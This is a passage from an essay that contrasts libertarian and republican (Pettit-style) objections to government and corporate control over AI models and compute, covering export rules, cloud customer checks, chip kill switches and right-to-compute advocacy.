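On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had planned an open launch and was holding back at the government's request. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats this as a practice of government approval, and Hashim and colleagues likewise say that the licensing regime in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration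 is already doing. OpenAI wanted good relations with the government and may have agreed for that reason, but it must also have known that the government had shut off its main competitor's best models two weeks before the request.

For Pettit, a credible threat is itself interference. A developer who could once release a model without showing it to the government now risks a letter by doing so. Libertarians also count a threat of unjustified force as a wrong, so after Kessler's remark the two camps should agree that the framework is less than fully voluntary. If he had said nothing, a libertarian would have no threat to point to and might call the cooperation voluntary. A republican would still say that developers were cooperating with someone who could stop them whenever he chose, like a slave who volunteers to work late for a kind master.

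Cooperating does not protect a company from this power. Anthropic worked with the government on testing for weeks before it released Fable 5, and still received the letter three days after the launch. A licensing statute with limited grounds for revocation would let a company rely on having passed the test, which the voluntary framework does not. A republican may therefore prefer compulsory licensing with good procedures to a voluntary scheme that leaves the government this power, even though the voluntary scheme seems to give companies more freedom. A libertarian would rather keep the scheme voluntary and remove the power. Anthropic's own position is closer to the republican one. On the day it switched off its models, it said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

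A new licensing law would not be enough. Unless Congress also narrowed the export power, a company could pass every test in the MONITOR Act and still get a letter under that power. The House bill on remote access that Rozenshtein mentions could make this worse, because it would give the commerce secretary a much firmer legal basis for controlling who uses a model over the internet. If that authority came without criteria or an appeal, developers would be more exposed than they were in June, when the secretary had to consider that a court might stop him.

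## Control of chips and cloud computing, by governments and by companies

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended export controls to some remote use of American technology without waiting for Congress. The rule covers computing power rather than models, but it too lets officials decide who may do large-scale AI work, and it attracts both objections.

### Chip export licences

A Chinese company barred by export controls from importing advanced chips could still rent time on them in a third country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that selling computing time was a service outside the export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

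The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that exception. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. This applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. A data centre can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites.

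The rule also requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. It took effect on 19 November, and the public may comment until 19 January. The department avoided the usual consultation beforehand by issuing it as an "interim final rule" (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

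To a libertarian, the rule violates the rights of both a willing seller and a willing buyer, whatever the buyer's nationality. The state may stop someone from arming an attacker, but this rule also covers a Chinese-owned company that forecasts the weather. The rule is a clear example of what Nozick called preventive restraint, because the harm depends on what someone may later decide to do with the chips.

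A republican would find the rule clear about who needs a licence, but not about who will get one. The owner of a data centre can work out whether a customer is over the limit. After that, officials review applications "on a case-by-case basis", and the courts have little power to overturn export decisions. The commerce secretary can also add countries to the list after consulting only the secretary of state or the national security adviser. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the remote-access rules by statute. A statute would give elected legislators more control over the power, but it would help applicants only if it also set criteria for decisions and allowed appeals.

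The new rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips that the Biden administration published in January 2025. In May 2025 the bureau announced that it would not enforce the scheme, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. The scheme became a good example of the kindly master, because exporters relied on a promise that officials could have withdrawn. Exporters also didn't know which earlier rules still applied. In May 2026 the bureau told them that a licence requirement from November 2023 had been in force all along, according to a lawyers' note on Mondaq.

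Congress may soon replace some of this discretion with statute. Legislators plan to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the sponsors needed and that they expected to release the final text within days. The bills had not become law as of 5 December.

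The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. Officials currently decide case by case whether China may buy the H200, which is one generation older. As with a moratorium, a republican should object less to the flat ban than to this case-by-case system, while a libertarian would rather keep the system because it allows some sales.

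The same bill would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Republican theorists want elected legislators to control officials, but this power would let legislators vote on a particular sale without having to apply any criteria. A company whose licence depends on such a vote is much like a developer whose permit depends on a referendum. Pettit's distinction between discretionary and discriminatory power implies that Congress should set general limits and leave individual sales to officials whose decisions a court can correct.

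### Duties on cloud providers

A government can also ask cloud companies to monitor their customers. In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain training runs to the department, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) explained. The proposal would also have let the department restrict or prohibit access by particular foreigners or by people in particular countries, according to the National Law Review.

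The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal, and in January 2026 House members drafted a bill that would require such checks. Meanwhile, the November export rule has introduced customer checks indirectly, because a data centre abroad can't know whether it needs a licence without finding out who owns its customers, directly or through other companies.

Libertarians object to the state forcing a company to inform on customers who have done nothing wrong. In their view, this is a smaller wrong than a licence requirement, since the customer can still do her work. A provider that chooses to ask for her passport wrongs nobody. Republicans worry more about what officials might do with the reports. A government that knows who is training which models can put pressure on them in other ways, so a republican would want limits on who sees the reports and how long the department keeps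 them.

The 2024 proposal had another defect that was more serious by republican standards. Providers would have had to report models "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", and almost any model that writes good code has such potential. A provider facing penalties for missing a report would probably report everything or turn away customers it was unsure about, and the department could always find a training run that somebody should have reported.

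A numerical trigger would work better, but it needs careful wording. If the developer who rents 20,000 chips for three months is using H100s, each can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so together they could do at most 1.6 × 10²⁶ over 90 days. Real training runs often reach only about 40% of peak speed, which would bring the total to 6 × 10²⁵. She would exceed a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations by the first calculation but not by the second. The peak-speed calculation protects her privacy better, because the provider can do it from the bill without looking at her work.

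### Controls built into chips

Export licences and customer checks depend on people obeying the law, which smugglers don't do, so engineers have proposed building the controls into the chips. Some of these controls only report information, while others can stop a chip from working.

A location check is of the first kind. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but he can't make it seem nearer unless he has stolen the key. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026),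 which cites the research centre CSET. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify the building a chip is in.

The Chip Security Act, also attached to the defence bill, would require some way of tracking advanced chips after export. The methods under discussion include inspections of data centres, statements by companies and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The industry association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but a cosponsor says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Rehman notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that any one of several mechanisms would satisfy the House committee's version, and the Commerce Department would choose which. The inspections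 would be "periodic" rather than unannounced, so an owner could hide smuggled chips beforehand.

A stronger control is a digital licence that expires. The chip checks that an authorised issuer has signed the licence, and slows down or stops if it runs out. In 2024 James Petrie described a version that manufacturers could install on some existing chips as a software update. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposed a more general device, with a separate processor that monitors the AI chip and a sealed enclosure that protects both from tampering. The processor could enforce many rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and its owners and foreign governments could inspect its design. Neither proposal appears to be in commercial use.

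Libertarian and republican objections to compute control differ most over controls built into chips. Libertarians care whether the chip's owner agreed to the control, while republicans care who can use it against her.

| Built-in control | Libertarian objection | Republican objection |
|---|---|---|
| By law, every chip has a permanent limit on how many others it can work with. | Strong, because every owner loses an option for good | Slight, because nobody can tighten or relax the limit for a particular owner |
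| By law, an agency can disable any chip at will. It has never done so. | Applies to the forced installation, even though every chip still works | Strong, although every chip still works |
| The maker can disable any chip at will, under a contract that the buyer signed. | Does not apply | Strong, unless buyers can easily get chips without the switch |

Pettit, as quoted by Hamilton, says that freedom requires "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door". A remote switch makes whoever controls it a doorkeeper over the owner's machine. An official with such a switch can stop a data centre's work in seconds, whereas without one he has to send somebody to the building, and the owner may have time to call a lawyer. Even if the official never uses the switch, a developer who knows about it has a reason to keep on good terms with him.

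An expiring permission is worse in this respect, because the official can stop the owner's chips by doing nothing. But a regulator has a good reason to want it, because a smuggler can block a shutdown order by disconnecting a chip from the internet, while a permission expires even if the chip is offline.

One proposed safeguard is shared authorisation. Suppose five people hold keys, and the chips need three signatures every quarter to keep working. Any three of the five can then stop the chips by refusing to sign. In general, if there are *n* key-holders and renewal takes *m* signatures, *n* − *m* + 1 of them can stop the chips. Requiring all five signatures therefore lets any one key-holder shut down the chips. If the chips instead keep running until they are ordered to stop, and that order takes all five signatures, any one key-holder can prevent a shutdown.

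Sharing the keys isn't enough, even with a sensible number of signatures. Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson that people dominate nobody until they can coordinate, but the system already gives key-holders a procedure for doing so. Sharing helps if the key-holders have different employers and interests, and if some rule limits the grounds on which they may refuse.

The chip might apply such a rule automatically, for example by renewing its own permission whenever it passes a location check. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose "Rule by Automation" Hamilton discusses, argue that automated government can reduce domination because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves officials less discretion. But they add that if a bank decides on loans by algorithm, its customers need some way to challenge the decisions, or the algorithm may carry out the will of its creators. With chips, a republican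 should worry about whoever can sign software updates, because that person can rewrite the rule. Engineers could make the rule unchangeable, but then nobody could correct mistakes in it.

A law requiring a court order before any shutdown would remove much of the official's impunity, but he could still break the law, and the developer would have a remedy only afterwards. If the court held one of the keys needed for any shutdown, even an official willing to break the law could not act alone. I think a chip with this protection, a fixed published rule and independent key-holders would meet most of the republican objection, at least for owners who can bring a case before that court. These measures would not address the libertarian objection, because the law would still require a lock in a machine that the owner has paid for.

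Somebody could also steal the keys to a kill switch, and would then have the same power as the agency without being bound by its rules. In an August 2025 statement opposing kill switches, Nvidia argued that building them into chips would be a gift to hackers. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but supporters of a switch have to show that they can protect it, as well as say who should control it.

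### People abroad

American export law still applies to chips after they are sold. For example, a Malaysian company that buys 5,000 chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur needs the US government's permission if it later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster points out that this requirement applies even to someone who took no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a licence to continue.

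American officials here decide what a Malaysian company may do in Malaysia with machines it owns, although Malaysians can't vote for those officials or for the Congress that gave them the power. This looks more like domination than a government's refusal to sell its own goods to foreigners does. The bureau also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" may face import restrictions or lose access to chips, so the Malaysian government has to consider what the American government wants too. The MATCH Act, the remaining chip bill attached to the defence bill, would go further by restricting what the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell and service. Partner countries would have 150 days to align their own controls with these restrictions, but no vote on them.

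Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive whose company supplies chips in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks had to meet new compliance requirements. He supported safeguards against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". By Pettit's tough-luck test, those customers have some reason to think that officials have judged them by their location.

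Remote switches would make foreigners' position worse. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask whether its H20 chips contained tracking or shut-off functions, which the company denied. Beijing also objected to the defence bill's chip measures this July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's government is poorly placed to argue for republican freedom because it does not answer to its own voters, but its citizens can still have a valid complaint about being subject to a foreign official.

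The libertarian objection extends easily to foreigners, because it rests on rights that people have regardless of citizenship. The republican objection is harder to extend, because republicans can't give every foreign buyer an equal share in controlling American policy, and a hearing for a company that supplies the Chinese army might reveal how American intelligence learned of the link. Skinner and Pettit have both argued, as Hamilton notes, that states too need protection from domination by outsiders. An agreement under which countries such as Malaysia help to set the criteria, and their companies can appeal to a joint panel, would be a partial answer, even if the panel heard the most sensitive evidence in secret.

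### Companies as gatekeepers

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies where chips are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the requirement. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* also describes a requirement that cloud providers join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

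Libertarians would object to this requirement if a government imposed it, but when Nvidia makes it a condition of sale, they normally see a company using its property as it likes and a buyer who can refuse the terms. They might hesitate in this case because Nvidia acted shortly before its chief executive had to answer questions in the Senate about smuggling. They would have no complaint if it had acted without government pressure.

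A cloud company may also end a customer's account. In January 2021 Amazon suspended its hosting of the social network Parler with about a day's notice, because of posts that encouraged violence. A judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service, and Parler was offline for about five weeks. An AI developer can also withdraw a customer's access to a model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to the programming company Windsurf with less than five days' notice, while OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf.

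Both companies had understandable reasons. Amazon did not want to host calls for violence, and Anthropic did not want to supply a competitor. A libertarian need only ask whether the company kept its contract, not whether its reasons were good. If the contract allowed the company to stop service, the customer has lost only something that belonged to somebody else, like the neighbours who borrowed the bus in Nozick's example. Cohen would answer that the owner's property right is itself backed by force, but that doesn't show who ought to have the right.

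Republicans ask whether the company could have done the same thing without a good reason. If it could, and the customer depends on the account, the company's power may be worse than that of an official who can refuse permits at will, because the official has to answer to an elected government.

Pettit says in *Republicanism* (1997) that a pharmacist who refuses without good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the customer, even though he only declines to act. The same reasoning answers a company that says it isn't interfering with anyone because it merely stops providing a service. Whether a refusal counts as interference depends largely on the customer's need and on the other suppliers available. A developer in the middle of a training run is closer in need to the pharmacist's customer than to a casual shopper.

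### Pettit's relaxed view of markets

In "Freedom in the Market" (2006), Pettit nevertheless denies that private property or trade is dominating in itself. He compares a system of property that has grown out of many people's separate decisions to the natural environment, which limits what people can do without subjecting them to anyone's will. An ordinary offer doesn't dominate anyone either, because it gives the person who receives it an extra option that she can refuse.

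Pettit applies the same thinking to jobs. In a labour market that works well, he argues, a worker whom one employer treats badly can go to another, so no employer has arbitrary power over her, even one who can dismiss her at will. This requires that there are other employers, that people can afford to leave, and that the law prevents the rich from using their wealth to control the poor. Where these conditions fail, Pettit wants the state to act, for instance through social security or limits on dismissal.

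Several critics think his definition commits him to a harsher view. Gerald Gaus, who was sympathetic to markets, argued in 2003 that republicanism is hostile to them. Buyers and sellers constantly have the power to affect one another's options, and they use it for their own purposes without tracking anyone else's interests. If this is domination, it occurs in every market, and Gaus took that as a reason to reject the republican definition.

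Alex Gourevitch defends a similar conclusion. In *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015), he describes nineteenth-century American labour activists who held that a worker without land or tools of his own could leave any particular employer but still had to work for someone, who would be his master. Elizabeth Anderson makes a related point about workers' right to quit in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that saying this right stops employers from being dictators is like saying Mussolini wasn't one because Italians could emigrate.

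An AI developer without chips is in much the same position as Gourevitch's worker. She can refuse any one cloud company, but she has to rent from one of them unless she has billions of dollars to build a data centre. Pettit can answer, as he answered Simpson and Kolodny, that companies which don't coordinate aren't jointly her master. I find this answer convincing for a small customer, who has dozens of companies to choose from, but much less convincing for frontier training, which few providers are large enough to support. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build AI models, so she may have to rent her chips from a competitor.

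### Hamilton on digital domination

Hamilton argues that companies already dominate people through the algorithms that select advertisements and posts on social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to hide his searches, or the resulting advertisements may appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. He changes his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, even though it has not stopped him from doing anything. Algorithms can also influence what users believe, and they do so in the interests of the companies that make them. Users have no comparable power over the companies.

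Hamilton also sees domination in politics, because executives and foreign actors can use these platforms to influence elections. States struggle to hold the companies to account because they operate in many countries and change their products faster than legislators can respond. He proposes giving people ways to hold the algorithms and their developers accountable.

Part of this argument works better for compute than for advertising. It's debatable whether a well-aimed advertisement interferes with anyone in Pettit's sense, since it may neither remove an option nor misrepresent one. A cloud company that closes an account plainly removes an option. Like Hamilton's shopper, its customers may also change their behaviour to avoid this, by dropping a product that would compete with the company's own or by keeping quiet about the company's faults. Cloud companies are just as international, and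 an AI start-up may go bankrupt before a regulator starts on its case.

But few people rent thousands of chips, whereas hardly anyone can avoid advertising and social media. Those who do rent them are mostly companies, and dominating a company matters to Pettit only through its effects on individuals. A cloud provider also has little influence over what its customers believe. Hamilton's argument about influence over beliefs applies much better to companies that run chatbots, since a developer can change how a model answers hundreds of millions of people without telling them. Compute providers affect those people indirectly by helping to determine which companies can offer a chatbot.

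### When a rival provider is enough

Robert Taylor's *Exit Left* (2017) centres its republican defence of markets on people's ability to leave. He argues that the state should put less effort into controlling how the powerful treat people and more into making it easy to get away from them. For compute, how well this remedy works depends on how hard it is to leave.

Suppose the developer pays $2 an hour for each of her 20,000 chips, or about $86 million for the 90 days. If moving to a rival would cost her $5 million, her provider can impose new terms that cost her up to $5 million before she has a reason to leave. That power is a nuisance to her, but it hardly makes the provider her master. Now suppose that no rival has 20,000 free chips for four months, and that each month of delay costs her $20 million. Leaving would then cost her $85 million, nearly as much as the whole job, so the provider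 could make her accept almost any terms.

The rivals also have to be independent, and they are not if they share a blacklist or all depend on the same supplier. Someone who falls out with one cloud company can go to another, but both probably buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's customers have some alternatives, since Google and Amazon design their own chips and Huawei sells its chips in China. But these may not be realistic for a small cloud company in Malaysia that has built its business around Nvidia's hardware and software, and if it refuses the monitoring software, it may have no other supplier.

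When switching cloud providers is too expensive, a legislature can make it cheaper. The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023, gives customers a right to switch and forbids providers to charge them for switching from January 2027. A right to switch does not help if rival providers have no chips to spare. In that case, a legislature could require large providers to give notice and reasons before they close an account, and could let customers take the dispute to an independent arbitrator. Providers would still need to stop attacks at once, so the law could let them suspend an account immediately if they justified the suspension within a few days.

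Libertarians would reject a duty on cloud companies to keep serving customers, because it forces a company to serve people it wants to refuse. Republicans should also be cautious, because an official who could decide which refusals of service were reasonable would gain power over every cloud company. They have least reason to impose such a duty on a small provider whose customers can switch to another in an afternoon.

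## Where policy debate runs the two objections together

In January 2026 a New Hampshire House committee heard testimony on HB 1124, the right-to-compute bill that the Senate later set aside for study. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, supported the bill in *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the "Right to Compute"* (2026), as did NetChoice (2026), which represents large internet businesses. Chinault testified for the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*. Morabito (2026) testified for ALEC, whose model bill HB 1124 builds on, in *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*. The Mackinac Center made a similar case for a Michigan law.

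Their sentences fall into three groups. Some oppose restriction as such, others oppose officials who answer to nobody, and others concern only money.

| Advocate | Against restriction as such | Against unaccountable officials | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason Foundation | Computing is "a critical affirmative right for innovators" | A town might approve a data centre and call it a nuisance after an election | The bill will "drive future investment" |
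| NetChoice | Speech and property depend on "the right to use technology" | The state should not get "a blank check to stifle innovation" | New Hampshire will remain "a haven for technological creators" |
| Chinault | Computing "is not a privilege to be granted by the state" | Access may come to depend on "administrative discretion" | Builders and investors will come |
| Morabito | The bill respects "fundamental private property rights" | The bill "limits government overreach" | Small firms can't easily afford to comply with AI laws |
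| Mackinac Center | Computing is "a natural extension of rights we already possess" | None | Michigan could gain an advantage over other states |

The groups' agreement is less independent than it appears in the table. The Mackinac Center's sentence about natural rights appears almost word for word in the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025). Taylor Barkley, who wrote that essay, works with Chinault at the Abundance Institute.

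The economic arguments don't depend on whether a law restricts anyone's freedom. They would support a licensing law that brought investment to New Hampshire by making customers trust AI more. But NetChoice argues that some rules cost so much to follow that they amount to bans, whatever the legislature intended. That argument is about interference as well as cost, because a developer who can't afford to comply can't do the work.

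Some phrases fit both objections. Chinault fears that access will depend on "arbitrary thresholds, licensing schemes, or administrative discretion". A legal limit of 10²⁶ operations is arbitrary in the everyday sense, since nobody can show that 2 × 10²⁶ would be a worse choice. But it is not arbitrary in Pettit's sense, because an official who applies it has almost no discretion. A libertarian can object to everything on Chinault's list, whereas a republican might want the threshold as a protection against administrative discretion.

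The claim that government should bear the burden of proof is just as ambiguous. In Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes innovators under right-to-compute laws as "innocent until proven guilty". ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) objects to laws that make citizens "petition agency bureaucrats". Libertarians object to having to petition at all, while republicans object if the bureaucrats can decide as they please.

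A person can hold all three views without contradiction, but an argument goes wrong when it uses a premise from one view to support a conclusion that only another could justify.

### From possible abuse to no rule at all

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering reviewing AI models before release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, objected that officials who can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. They might first ask for proof that a model won't help anyone build a cyber weapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel concluded that testing should stay voluntary.

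1. Officials who can veto a release could use the veto for political ends.
2. Developers should not be exposed to such a power.
3. So the government should not require approval before release.

Both premises are reasonable, and a republican would accept them, but they show only that officials should not have an unconstrained veto. If the law required an agency to approve every model that passed a published cyber-security test, and a court could enforce this, the agency would have no lawful way to hold a model back over its political slant. To conclude that there should be no veto at all, Loesel needs a further premise, that such constraints would not last.

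The James Madison Institute's essay has the same gap. It cites the "sweeping discretion" of agencies as a reason for a right against all restrictions, including those that leave officials no discretion.

Officials may still be able to block models after a licensing rule is removed. A month after Loesel wrote, the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic's models, although no statute required approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how officials could next, without such a statute, secretly name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, and leave the Democrats out.

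The argument becomes valid if it concludes that the law should constrain the power. The Center for American Progress reaches that conclusion. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The Reason Foundation's one suggested amendment to HB 1124 would also constrain a power by law. It would make towns consider possible nuisances before they approve a data centre and forbid them to reopen the question afterwards. A republican would want the amendment to also give neighbours some recourse if the data centre turns out louder than its owner promised.

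In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) shows that a libertarian can keep the two objections separate. Londoño calls approval on the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "deeply flawed", but argues that the informal system behind the June order might be worse because officials need not publish reasons or hear appeals. Londoño asks Congress for a regime with statutory limits.

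Separating the objections also helps in choosing a remedy. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) warns that approval would be slow and would politicise AI development. It notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, which is a good reason to give an AI agency a short deadline. But an official could meet the deadline and still reject a critic's application, so developers also need approval criteria and a right to appeal.

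### Free of government and free to compute

In an article for the State Policy Network, a group of conservative and libertarian think tanks, Barkley and Chinault describe a right to compute as an assurance that "all of us are free to access computational resources". But the laws they support restrain only governments, so a student would still have no access if every cloud company turned them away.

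The argument is that people are free to compute if the government doesn't restrict them. A libertarian can make this valid by defining freedom in terms of rights. But then the law guarantees only that the state won't stop her from buying chips from a willing seller, which is valuable but much less than access to compute.

Barkley and Chinault themselves seem to worry about private power. They warn that restrictions on computing might force people to "rely exclusively on centralized cloud providers". Apart from the price, it is hard to see why this would matter if a company's power over its customers were harmless. The James Madison Institute's essay gives a stronger reason to worry, arguing that access to computing increasingly determines who can take full part in economic, civic and intellectual life. If so, anyone who can withhold access, inside or outside government, has power over people's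 lives.

The other way to repair the argument is to add the premise that people can easily leave a supplier that treats them badly. This is true of laptops and small cloud accounts, but advocates would have to show that it is also true of frontier training.

### Drugs, aircraft and sandwiches

Supporters of licensing often answer critics by pointing to other industries. In a passage quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*, Markus Anderljung and colleagues note that governments commonly require licences in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. These examples challenge the view that a free country never makes people ask permission before doing something risky. A strict libertarian can reply that those licences are wrong too, but most people won't find that attractive. A moderate libertarian has to explain why AI is different.

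The comparison does not address the fear of what an AI regulator would do with its power. Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, contains the transcript of a late 2025 debate between Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Tegmark wanted companies to prove to independent experts that their most powerful systems were safe before releasing them. Ball replied that AI is so general that the regulator would probably end up with very broad authority, which industries that felt threatened by AI could use "as a cudgel to prevent technological change". He also thought licensing could make tyranny more likely by helping a small group control the technology.

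Tegmark said he would return to a different point, and asked Ball whether it was reasonable to regulate superintelligence less than sandwiches. That is a fair challenge to someone who opposes all safety rules, but it doesn't address Ball's concern about the regulator's power. A health inspector has little power over the rest of the economy, while the regulator Ball described would have a great deal. Later in the debate, Ball objected to requiring some group's approval before anyone may build superintelligence, and Tegmark answered, "Just like drugs." This comparison fits better because Ball was now objecting to the permission requirement itself.

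To answer the worry about power, supporters of licensing have to show what constrains the officials who license drugs and aircraft, and that the same constraints would work for AI. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators rely on detailed standards for parts, down to the chemistry of a turbine. Such standards leave officials little room to favour anyone, but nobody has written comparable ones for general AI models. Tegmark's best example was nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. A numerical limit like this would constrain an AI regulator too, but only if people could measure the risk, which they can't yet do. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), also see several reasons to think that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly.

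Some supporters draw the comparison but also propose safeguards against abuse. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues from cars, medicines and nuclear energy that "AI should be no different". But Sexton also warns that a president could abuse a power over releases, and asks for transparent evaluations and for refusals that are temporary and reversible where possible. These safeguards answer much of Ball's worry. They would answer more of it if they included an appeal and a more definite test than whether a model is "safe to release".

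### A democratic regulator

The sponsor of New Hampshire's constitutional amendment on computing got the idea from Steve Cobb, who works for an AI start-up. Cobb summarized it for Pluribus News in almost purely libertarian terms: "You have the right to do something until you violate somebody else's rights." In the same article, Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports AI regulation, called the proposals out of touch and said that "poll after poll" showed public support for rules. Anderljung and colleagues also cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported pre-approval of certain AI systems, but they are not responding to libertarians.

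Polls don't rebut Cobb's argument, though they are a good way to persuade a legislator. If people have a right to compute until they violate someone else's rights, a majority has no more authority than a minority to stop them sooner. Nozick makes the same point with his example of the woman with four suitors.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint gives a more careful version of the democratic argument, that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone" must decide the rules for AI. OpenAI was not proposing a licence, because the federal evaluator in its plan could not block a release, but supporters of licensing can make the same argument. The argument has some force for a republican who fears being subject to a few AI companies.

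It is incomplete even for republicans. OpenAI wants "adaptive" institutions that update their own standards, and the Institute for Security and Technology observes that adaptive in practice means discretionary. US law normally requires an agency to consult the public and give reasons before it changes a binding rule, and the institute criticises the blueprint for omitting this requirement. An election every two or four years gives a developer little control over an agency that can rewrite its test between elections without explaining why.

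McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, replies to an OpenAI paper that appealed to democracy. He argues that 50.1% of the population may agree on something without its being the will of the people, and that a free society leaves people a large area in which to decide for themselves. He borrows Alexis de Tocqueville's warning about citizens who imagine that when they obey the state they obey only themselves. Better procedures would not answer this objection. But McGarry also complains that officials acted for their own reasons, not for the public, when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February. That complaint is about accountability, and courts and clear statutes could go a long way toward meeting it. The essay treats both objections as reasons to keep the government out.

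A supporter of licensing can still appeal to democracy when answering the libertarian, but has to argue first that the training run is dangerous. Nozick's theory may allow people to stop a gravely dangerous run, but somebody has to decide how much danger is too much. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide that than a developer who profits from the run. In this argument, the legislature's decision doesn't override anyone's rights, because those rights leave the question open.

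### The best case for joining the objections

Someone who cares only about arbitrary power may still think a simple ban on interference is the best protection against it. If the law forbids AI licences, anyone can tell that an official who demands one is breaking it. A law that allows licences with fair procedures is harder to monitor, because people must keep checking that the criteria are clear, the appeals work and the exceptions stay few, and most people don't have time for this, though the companies that need licences do.

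Loesel's argument lacked the premise that constraints on officials tend not to last, and this argument supplies it. Loesel's own evidence comes from China, where the government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and required security assessments for public generative AI services in 2023. Loesel says that officials designed these as light duties to apply after a product's release, but later turned the registry into a licence by withholding approval until models conformed to "core socialist values". Lawfare adds a more ordinary reason to expect discretion to last, which is that laws without an expiry date tend to stay on the books.

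Another reason is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Brookings' *Licensing AI Is Not the Answer but It Contains the Answers* recalls that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that large companies can pay for lawyers and lobbyists and survive a delay, while start-ups and university laboratories cannot. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* also objects to the high cost of complying before a release. Exempting small companies helps only while they stay small. The Institute for Security and Technology compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. It also warns that an agency that revises its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has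 the most technical expertise, usually the large developers in the case of AI.

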